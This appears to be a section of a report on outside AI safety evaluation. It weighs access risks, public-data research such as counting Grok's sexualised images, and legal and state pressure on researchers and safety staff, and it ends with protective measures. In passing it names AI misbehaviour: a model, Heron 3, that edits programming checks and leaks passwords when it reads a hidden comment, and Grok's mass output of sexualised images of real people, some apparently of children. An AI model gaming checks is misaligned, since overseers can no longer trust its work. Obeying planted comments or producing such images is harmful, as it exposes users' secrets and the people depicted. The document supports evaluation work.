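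### What companies fear from outside access

AI companies object that outsiders might steal, leak or misuse what they see. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) lists seven kinds of security risk, including model theft, stolen login details and access that continues after the work ends. Google supported the project, which drew on 39 experts from companies, governments and evaluation groups. Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert acknowledge that many of the risks are potential ones that nobody has publicly documented.

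Charnock and colleagues warn, for example, that an evaluator with a version of the model that refuses nothing could use it to plan a cyberattack, and that one who works for several companies might unintentionally carry technical secrets between them. They consider leaks unlikely but recommend accounts that expire automatically, logs of everything an evaluator does, and software that lets evaluators study a model's internals without downloading the model.

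The fear of theft justifies strict controls on people who work inside a company or handle a model's weights, but not a ban on a customer who tests a released model, because she sees nothing that other customers can't. The fear of misuse is more relevant to her. If a company exempted anyone who claimed to be a researcher, people who wanted help with a weapon would make the same claim. Some vetting is therefore reasonable for the most dangerous tests, but a test of whether Heron 3 edits programming checks shouldn't need it.

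### Research that needs no permission

Researchers can test an open-weight model on their own computers, where no company can suspend their accounts. Longpre and colleagues say this is one reason so much safety research used Meta's Llama models. But these models still come with licences. Llama 2's, for example, ended the rights of any user who used the model's outputs in intellectual property litigation. The largest models also need expensive hardware.

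A result from an open-weight model may suggest what to look for in a closed one, but it can't show that the closed one behaves the same way. The closed model was trained differently, and its developer may add filters that outsiders can't copy.

Outsiders can also study what an AI system produces in public. In late December 2025 and January 2026, users of X asked its chatbot, Grok, to undress people in photographs, and Grok's account posted the results publicly. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, examined a random sample of 20,000 of the roughly 4.6 million images Grok had posted in 11 days. It estimated that about 3 million were sexualised, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children. The New York Times estimated that at least 1.8 million of the 4.4 million images Grok posted over nine days were sexualised images of women.

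The samples were too large for chance to explain much of the difference between the two main estimates. An estimate of 23,000 corresponds to about 100 images in the Center's sample, so chance alone would give a range of roughly 19,000 to 28,000. Definitions probably matter more than chance. The Center also counted men and children, and the Center and the other group each had to decide which images were sexualised. How old a person in a generated picture looks is also a matter of judgement.

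Neither count includes images that people made privately in the Grok app or shows how many requests Grok refused. The counts also can't establish what the company's managers knew. Researchers can't preserve all of this material the way Mnemonic preserved war footage, because some of it may be illegal to possess.

Satellite images can provide some information about an AI company's resources, but not about how its models behave. Epoch AI, for example, uses them to estimate the computing capacity of large AI data centres.

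Analysts can often see a site's cooling equipment and electrical substations, even though the roof hides the chips. From these they estimate how much power the site can use, and then how many chips that power could run. A site whose visible equipment could support 200 megawatts could run 200,000 chips if each chip and its share of the other equipment needs 1 kilowatt, but only 100,000 if each needs 2 kilowatts. An analyst who doesn't know the type of chip could therefore be wrong by a factor of two, even with a perfect image.

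Construction records, equipment orders and company statements can narrow the range of possibilities. But a photograph of a finished building doesn't show whether the company has filled it with chips, or whether it is using those chips to train a new model or to answer customers' questions.

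## Lawsuits, state pressure and retaliation

A researcher who works from public posts or satellite images doesn't need a company's permission, but the company can still sue her or demand her private messages. A government can bar her from the country, and an employer can dismiss the staff who helped her. Open-source investigators have faced most of these pressures for years, and people who study AI companies and online platforms now face some of them too.

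### Prigozhin's claim against Eliot Higgins

In December 2021 the Russian businessman Yevgeny Prigozhin sued Higgins for libel in London over tweets that connected him with the Wagner Group, a mercenary force. The tweets linked to articles by Bellingcat, CNN and Der Spiegel, according to *Yevgeniy Prigozhin’s SLAPP Action Against Bellingcat Founder Is Struck Out* (2022), a statement by Higgins's lawyers, McCue Jury & Partners. Prigozhin did not sue any of the three organisations in London, although CNN had 55 million Twitter followers and Higgins had fewer than 145,000.

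The lawyers called the case a SLAPP, short for "strategic lawsuit against public participation". Someone who brings a SLAPP hopes the cost and worry of a defence will silence a critic, even if the claim fails. Prigozhin was under British sanctions at the time, but the government had given him special licences to pay his London lawyers and fly them to St Petersburg. It tightened the rules after openDemocracy revealed this.

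Higgins never had to prove in court that his tweets were true. Prigozhin's lawyers withdrew in March 2022, soon after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, and in May the High Court struck out his claim because he had repeatedly disobeyed its orders. His company complained that political pressure had driven the lawyers away and that no other firm dared to take the case. That may well be true, which makes the result weak evidence of how an English judge would have treated the tweets. Prigozhin admitted later that year that he had founded Wagner.

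Higgins still lost £70,000, according to *Law firm OK to represent Russian warlord against UK editor* (Maher, 2025). A court can order a claimant to set money aside in case he loses, but Prigozhin needed a Treasury licence to do so, and his lawyers withdrew before the Treasury had decided. The solicitors' regulator took no action against the firm because it found no evidence that the firm knew Prigozhin ran Wagner.

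Tax Policy Associates (2026), a British think tank that investigates tax avoidance, announced in March that a court had thrown out an £8 million libel claim against it without a trial and ruled that the case was a SLAPP. But the anti-SLAPP protections Britain passed in 2023 cover only claims connected with economic crime, and a bill with wider protections failed in 2024. If Heron's developer sued the researcher in London over her report, she probably couldn't use the 2023 protections.

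Some people who sue over an online accusation have good reason to. The student whom the Seven Network wrongly named as the Bondi Junction attacker was entitled to demand a remedy. An anti-SLAPP law therefore has to let a judge separate legitimate claims from those meant to silence critics before the defendant runs out of money.

### X's claim against the Center for Countering Digital Hate

X sued the Center in July 2023 over its reports on hate speech and misinformation. According to JURIST's *US federal judge dismisses lawsuit by X against nonprofit anti-hate speech organization* (2024), X accused the Center of violating X's terms of service by "scraping" data (collecting it automatically) and of running a "scare campaign" to drive away advertisers. YubaNet reports that X blamed the Center for "tens of millions of dollars" in lost advertising. X did not sue for libel, so it didn't have to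 show that anything in the reports was false.

In March 2024 Judge Charles Breyer dismissed the case and used California's anti-SLAPP law to strike out X's claims. He thought it "evident" that X had sued to silence its critics, according to NDTV's *Elon Musk's X Corp Appeals Dismissal Of Lawsuit Against Anti-Hate Group*. He also dismissed the claims against a co-defendant, the European Climate Foundation, partly because a California court had no jurisdiction over it, according to the foundation's law firm, Manatt. X appealed, and the appeal judges seemed sceptical of its claims at a hearing, according to Law360's *9th Circ. Judges Doubt X's Claims Against Anti-Hate Group*.

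This case matters to AI evaluators because AI companies' terms also forbid much of what a safety test involves. The Knight First Amendment Institute, which supported the Center in court, argued that a company should not be able to use a contract claim to win damages when criticism harms its reputation. Breyer's ruling supports that argument, but it doesn't give researchers a right to break a company's terms. A company that could prove a direct loss, such as the cost of repairing a server, might do better than X did.

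The protection also depends on the court. Since October 2025, defendants in federal courts in California can no longer appeal immediately if their anti-SLAPP motions fail (Turner, Laidman and colleagues, 2025, *Ninth Circuit Removes Right to Immediate Appeal From Denials of California Anti-SLAPP*). They may have to pay for the rest of the case before appealing. X sued another critic, the campaign group Media Matters, in a federal court in Texas, where the state's anti-SLAPP law doesn't apply. By mid-2025, Media Matters had reportedly spent about $15 million on lawyers.

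### OpenAI's subpoenas to nonprofits

In 2025 OpenAI sent subpoenas, which are legal demands for documents or testimony, to at least seven nonprofits that had criticised it, according to NBC News. The recipient of a subpoena need not be accused of anything. OpenAI was fighting a lawsuit by Elon Musk, who wanted to stop it from becoming a more conventional company. One of the nonprofits was Encode, a small group that had filed a brief supporting part of Musk's case and was campaigning for SB 53, a California AI safety law.

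Nathan Calvin, Encode's lawyer, said that a sheriff's deputy brought the papers to his home one evening in August, and that OpenAI wanted his private messages about SB 53. Tyler Johnston of the Midas Project, another small group, said OpenAI asked for the names of every journalist, congressional office and former employee his group had talked to about the company's restructuring.

Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, replied that subpoenas are normal in litigation. Encode had taken Musk's side, and OpenAI wanted to know who was funding the group and whether it was coordinating with Musk. That was a reasonable question. The Future of Life Institute, which was also subpoenaed, had taken money from Musk in the past. But OpenAI could have asked about Musk's money without demanding every message about a state law or a list of the journalists a group had spoken to. Joshua Achiam, an OpenAI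 executive, wrote publicly that the subpoenas didn't seem great.

Encode answered OpenAI's reasonable question, saying that Musk did not fund it, but refused to hand over the documents. Calvin wrote in October 2025 that OpenAI had never responded. That was a good result for Encode, but it needed a lawyer to achieve it, and other groups might have handed over their messages to avoid a fight. Johnston said that insurers refused to cover The Midas Project because of its dispute with OpenAI.

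### Russia's measures against Bellingcat

Russia labelled Bellingcat a "foreign agent" in 2021 and an "undesirable organisation" in July 2022. The second label makes organising the group's work in Russia a crime punishable by up to six years in prison. People who take part or donate also risk prosecution. Russian prosecutors said Bellingcat threatened the country's security and constitutional order.

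Bellingcat responded that it had no legal, financial or staff presence in Russia, so it was unclear how the decision would affect it. Being abroad protected the organisation, but not volunteers in Russia who geolocate videos or readers there who share a link.

Distance did not fully protect Bellingcat's staff either. Between 2020 and 2023, a group of Bulgarians based in Britain spied for Russia on Christo Grozev, who had led its investigations of the Skripal suspects. They followed him on flights, watched his home in Vienna from a rented flat, and discussed kidnapping or killing him. He also accepted a Facebook friend request from one of them. Jan Marsalek, a fugitive Austrian executive, directed the group.

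The police helped Grozev against this by warning him and arresting the group. Publishing his methods could not have helped. Three members of the group pleaded guilty, a London jury convicted three more in March 2025, and the judge sentenced the six to a total of more than 50 years in prison. Grozev had meanwhile left Vienna for the United States because the Austrian authorities couldn't guarantee his safety.

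### The US visa measures

Few AI researchers risk being kidnapped, but many work in a country where they are not citizens, so a government can put pressure on them through their visas. In December 2025 the US State Department told its consulates to look closely at applicants for skilled-worker visas who had worked in content moderation or fact-checking. On 23 December it barred five Europeans from the US. One was Thierry Breton, who had helped write the EU's Digital Services Act as a European commissioner. The other four ran organisations that study or campaign against online hate and disinformation, including Imran Ahmed, the British head of the Center for Countering Digital Hate.

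Secretary of State Marco Rubio said that the five had led efforts to coerce American platforms into censoring American viewpoints. The government's best argument is that a country may refuse entry to foreigners who try to restrict its citizens' speech, and that American law gives the government a lot of discretion over visas. Ahmed's group counts posts, but it also urges advertisers and lawmakers to pressure platforms.

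But Breton could threaten companies with penalties when he held public office, while Ahmed could only publish and persuade. If urging an advertiser to leave a platform counts as censorship, so might a report that persuades a hospital to stop using a chatbot. A foreign researcher who can't tell which reports the government will treat as coercion has a reason to avoid the subject.

Ahmed was living in the United States as a permanent resident with an American wife and child, so he faced deportation, not just a refused visa. He had lawyers ready over Christmas and sued on 24 December. The next day a federal judge in New York temporarily barred the government from detaining or deporting him. The order did not decide whether the policy was lawful, and it did not help the four others, who were abroad. The Center kept working, and in January it published its estimate of the sexualised images that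 Grok had posted.

### Retaliation against sources

A company or government that can't punish an investigator may be able to punish the people who help her. In December 2020 Bellingcat and its partners used leaked phone and flight records to identify the Russian security officers who had followed the opposition politician Alexei Navalny before his poisoning. Most of the journalists were abroad, but within weeks Russian authorities charged a police officer in Samara with leaking flight data. This is a practical argument for open-source methods, because using public evidence, such as a photograph of a billboard, doesn't expose an insider to prosecution for leaking it.

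Evaluators who work inside a company depend on its staff to explain what the files mean. Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three people who worked on safety. Tomek Korbak had been the technical contact for METR and Redwood Research's inquiry into the Hugging Face attack, Mikita Balesni had worked on OpenAI's own investigation, and Jasmine Wang was a programme manager. Their accounts appear in NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) and Forlini's *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (2026).

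| Person | Reason OpenAI gave, by the person's own account | The person's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Korbak | The way he had communicated with METR | Talking to METR was his job, and nobody told him which messages were wrong or put the reason in writing |
| Balesni | Speaking too much to outside safety groups, which he took as a suggestion that he had leaked company secrets | He never shared the company's intellectual property |
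| Wang | Opening an executive's email | OpenAI had given her access for recruiting, and did not remove it when she asked |

OpenAI said an investigation had found that all three fired researchers broke clear policies on sensitive information. It told NPR that each had done so more than once, and that the problems went beyond their work with an outside evaluation group. In a statement quoted in ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), it said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". In an internal memo that OpenAI gave to reporters, a research leader agreed with the researchers' recommendations, which included keeping outside evaluators and preserving people's ability to monitor models.

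Outsiders can't tell who is right, because they haven't seen the messages, the policies or the results of the investigation. OpenAI may have good reasons not to publish these. But privacy wouldn't prevent it from telling the three in writing what they had done, and Balesni publicly invited it to do so. If their account of the meetings is accurate, OpenAI's failure to tell them is the weakest part of its case.

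The researchers also feared that OpenAI would use their dismissal to end its work with METR. OpenAI signed a new agreement with METR in November, which counts against that prediction. The agreement isn't evidence of why OpenAI dismissed them, or of whether their former colleagues now speak less freely to outsiders, as the researchers also feared. An embedded team could get some evidence of whether employees are less willing to talk by recording how many it asks for an interview and how many refuse. The team should tell readers if, for example, 18 of 20 agree in one month and 9 of 20 a few months later.

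In a similar earlier dispute, OpenAI dismissed Leopold Aschenbrenner in 2024. He said the company had accused him of leaking after he showed outside researchers a safety document from which he had removed the sensitive parts. OpenAI disputed his account. In June 2024, current and former employees of AI companies signed a public letter asking for safe ways to raise concerns, as thezvi recounted in *OpenAI #8*.

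Existing protections mostly don't cover people like Korbak. SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, forbids large AI developers from punishing certain safety staff for reporting catastrophic dangers to the authorities or to suitable people within the company. An engineer who answers an evaluator's question isn't making that kind of report. The AI Evaluator Forum letter doesn't protect the engineer either, because its condition on retaliation covers evaluators, not the staff who talk to them.

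### Secrecy about government testing

In June 2026, a US executive order called for a "voluntary framework" under which companies would give the government access to their top models up to 30 days before release. The Information reported in November that officials would not disclose information about the framework (*Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*).

Some secrecy about such tests is necessary, but officials can also cite security to hide a badly designed test or favours to one company. Whether withholding a piece of information is justified depends on what someone could do with it.

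| Information | Case for keeping it secret | What officials could still publish |
|---|---|---|
| Test questions about weapons | Strong, since readers could misuse them and developers could train on them | The subjects, the number of questions and how graders scored the answers |
| A flaw that attackers could use | Strong until a fix exists, weaker afterwards | That a flaw exists, and when officials will reconsider |
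| Which agencies test models, and under what rules | Weak | The full rules |
| Whether a company released a model despite a warning | Weak for the fact itself, stronger for the technical details | The date of the warning and the company's response |

Secret evidence can still be checked independently. In the MH17 case, the United States kept its intelligence on the missile launch classified but gave Dutch investigators a written summary they could use. A Dutch counter-terrorism prosecutor saw the secret material and confirmed that it supported the summary. The public had to trust him, but he did not work for the agency that had collected the intelligence. A judge or a congressional committee could check secret AI test results in the same way.

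Researchers in the United States can also request records under the Freedom of Information Act and sue if an agency refuses, though a lawsuit can take years. The Act exempts classified material and trade secrets, and an agency would probably cite both exemptions against a request for "all records about AI testing". A better request is for a document that officials would struggle to call secret, such as a blank copy of the agreement that companies sign.

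### Protective measures and their costs

Legal review before publication is probably worth paying for, but the evidence is indirect. The Center for Countering Digital Hate and Tax Policy Associates both defeated weak claims without a trial, so good lawyers clearly help once a case begins. Careful wording may prevent some claims, but it didn't protect Higgins, whose lawyers said his tweets repeated what large news organisations had already reported. Review takes time as well as money, and a nervous lawyer may cut accurate statements that the company should have to answer.

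Insurance can make sense even when the premium exceeds the expected loss. Suppose a small group has a 2% chance each year of facing a lawsuit that costs £70,000, which averages £1,400 a year. If the group has only £40,000 in the bank, it can afford a £3,000 annual premium but not the lawsuit. The Midas Project's experience suggests buying the policy before the first dispute. The group should also check that the policy covers subpoenas, since some policies pay only for claims against the insured.

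Keeping copies has the strongest record of any measure here, because Mnemonic's archive has repeatedly supplied videos that had disappeared elsewhere. There is less evidence that spreading the copies across several countries helps. Doing so should protect against a police raid or a blocked server, but a court can order a researcher to delete every copy she controls, wherever it is. An independent organisation abroad should therefore hold at least one copy. She must not use this arrangement to evade a lawful order, and she shouldn't send personal data abroad without checking the law. Each extra holder also adds to the risk of a leak. If four organisations each have a 2% chance of a leak in a year, the chance of at least one is about 8%.

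Joint publication has a good record of keeping investigations going. After a car bomb killed the Maltese journalist Daphne Caruana Galizia in 2017, 18 news organisations continued her investigations and published the results together. It protects partners from lawsuits less reliably. CNN and Der Spiegel had published similar claims about Prigozhin, but he sued the man with the least money. Partners should agree in writing beforehand to share the costs if somebody sues only one of them. Joint publication also takes more time, and the most cautious partner's lawyers may end up deciding what everyone publishes.

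Having several funders helps an organisation survive the loss of one. The Organized Crime and Corruption Reporting Project, a network of investigative journalists, relied heavily on American government money. When the Trump administration froze foreign aid in early 2025, the network laid off about a fifth of its staff, but it had other donors and kept publishing. An organisation funded only by that money would have closed. However, each additional funder means more reports to write, and having several offers less protection if they all depend on the same government or industry.

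A company and its evaluator should write down which employees may share what with the evaluator, and who can approve an exception. If OpenAI had such a document for Korbak's work with METR, either side could now point to the rule it relied on. No case shows that such rules prevent retaliation, but they would make a false accusation easier to answer. They suit employees who speak with permission. When an employee reports wrongdoing secretly, the evaluator should keep as little identifying information as possible, because the subpoenas to the nonprofits show how a company's lawyers might search an evaluator's files for her name. Once a subpoena arrives, however, deleting anything it covers may be a crime.

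The last measure is a plan for others to publish if the team can't. Forbidden Stories, a group of journalists based in Paris, stores material for reporters under threat and continues their work if they are killed or jailed. The Colombian journalist Rafael Moreno arranged to share his files with the group in October 2022, and a gunman killed him days later. Reporters from several countries finished his investigations and published them the next year. The plan didn't prevent his killing, so there is no reason to assume that it deters attackers, though it might deter some if they know about it.

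An evaluator is more likely to need such a plan because of an injunction, a lost visa or an illness. The Heron researcher could leave an encrypted copy of her record and draft with a university group in another country, and message the group every Monday. She shouldn't have a computer publish everything automatically if a message doesn't arrive. If she has a 1% chance of missing any given Monday for a harmless reason, she has about a 41% chance of missing at least one in a year (1 − 0.99⁵²). Instead, if she misses a message, two named colleagues should call her, take legal advice and decide together whether to publish. The group's copy of the draft should leave out anything she would never publish herself, such as the hidden comment that makes Heron 3 leak passwords.
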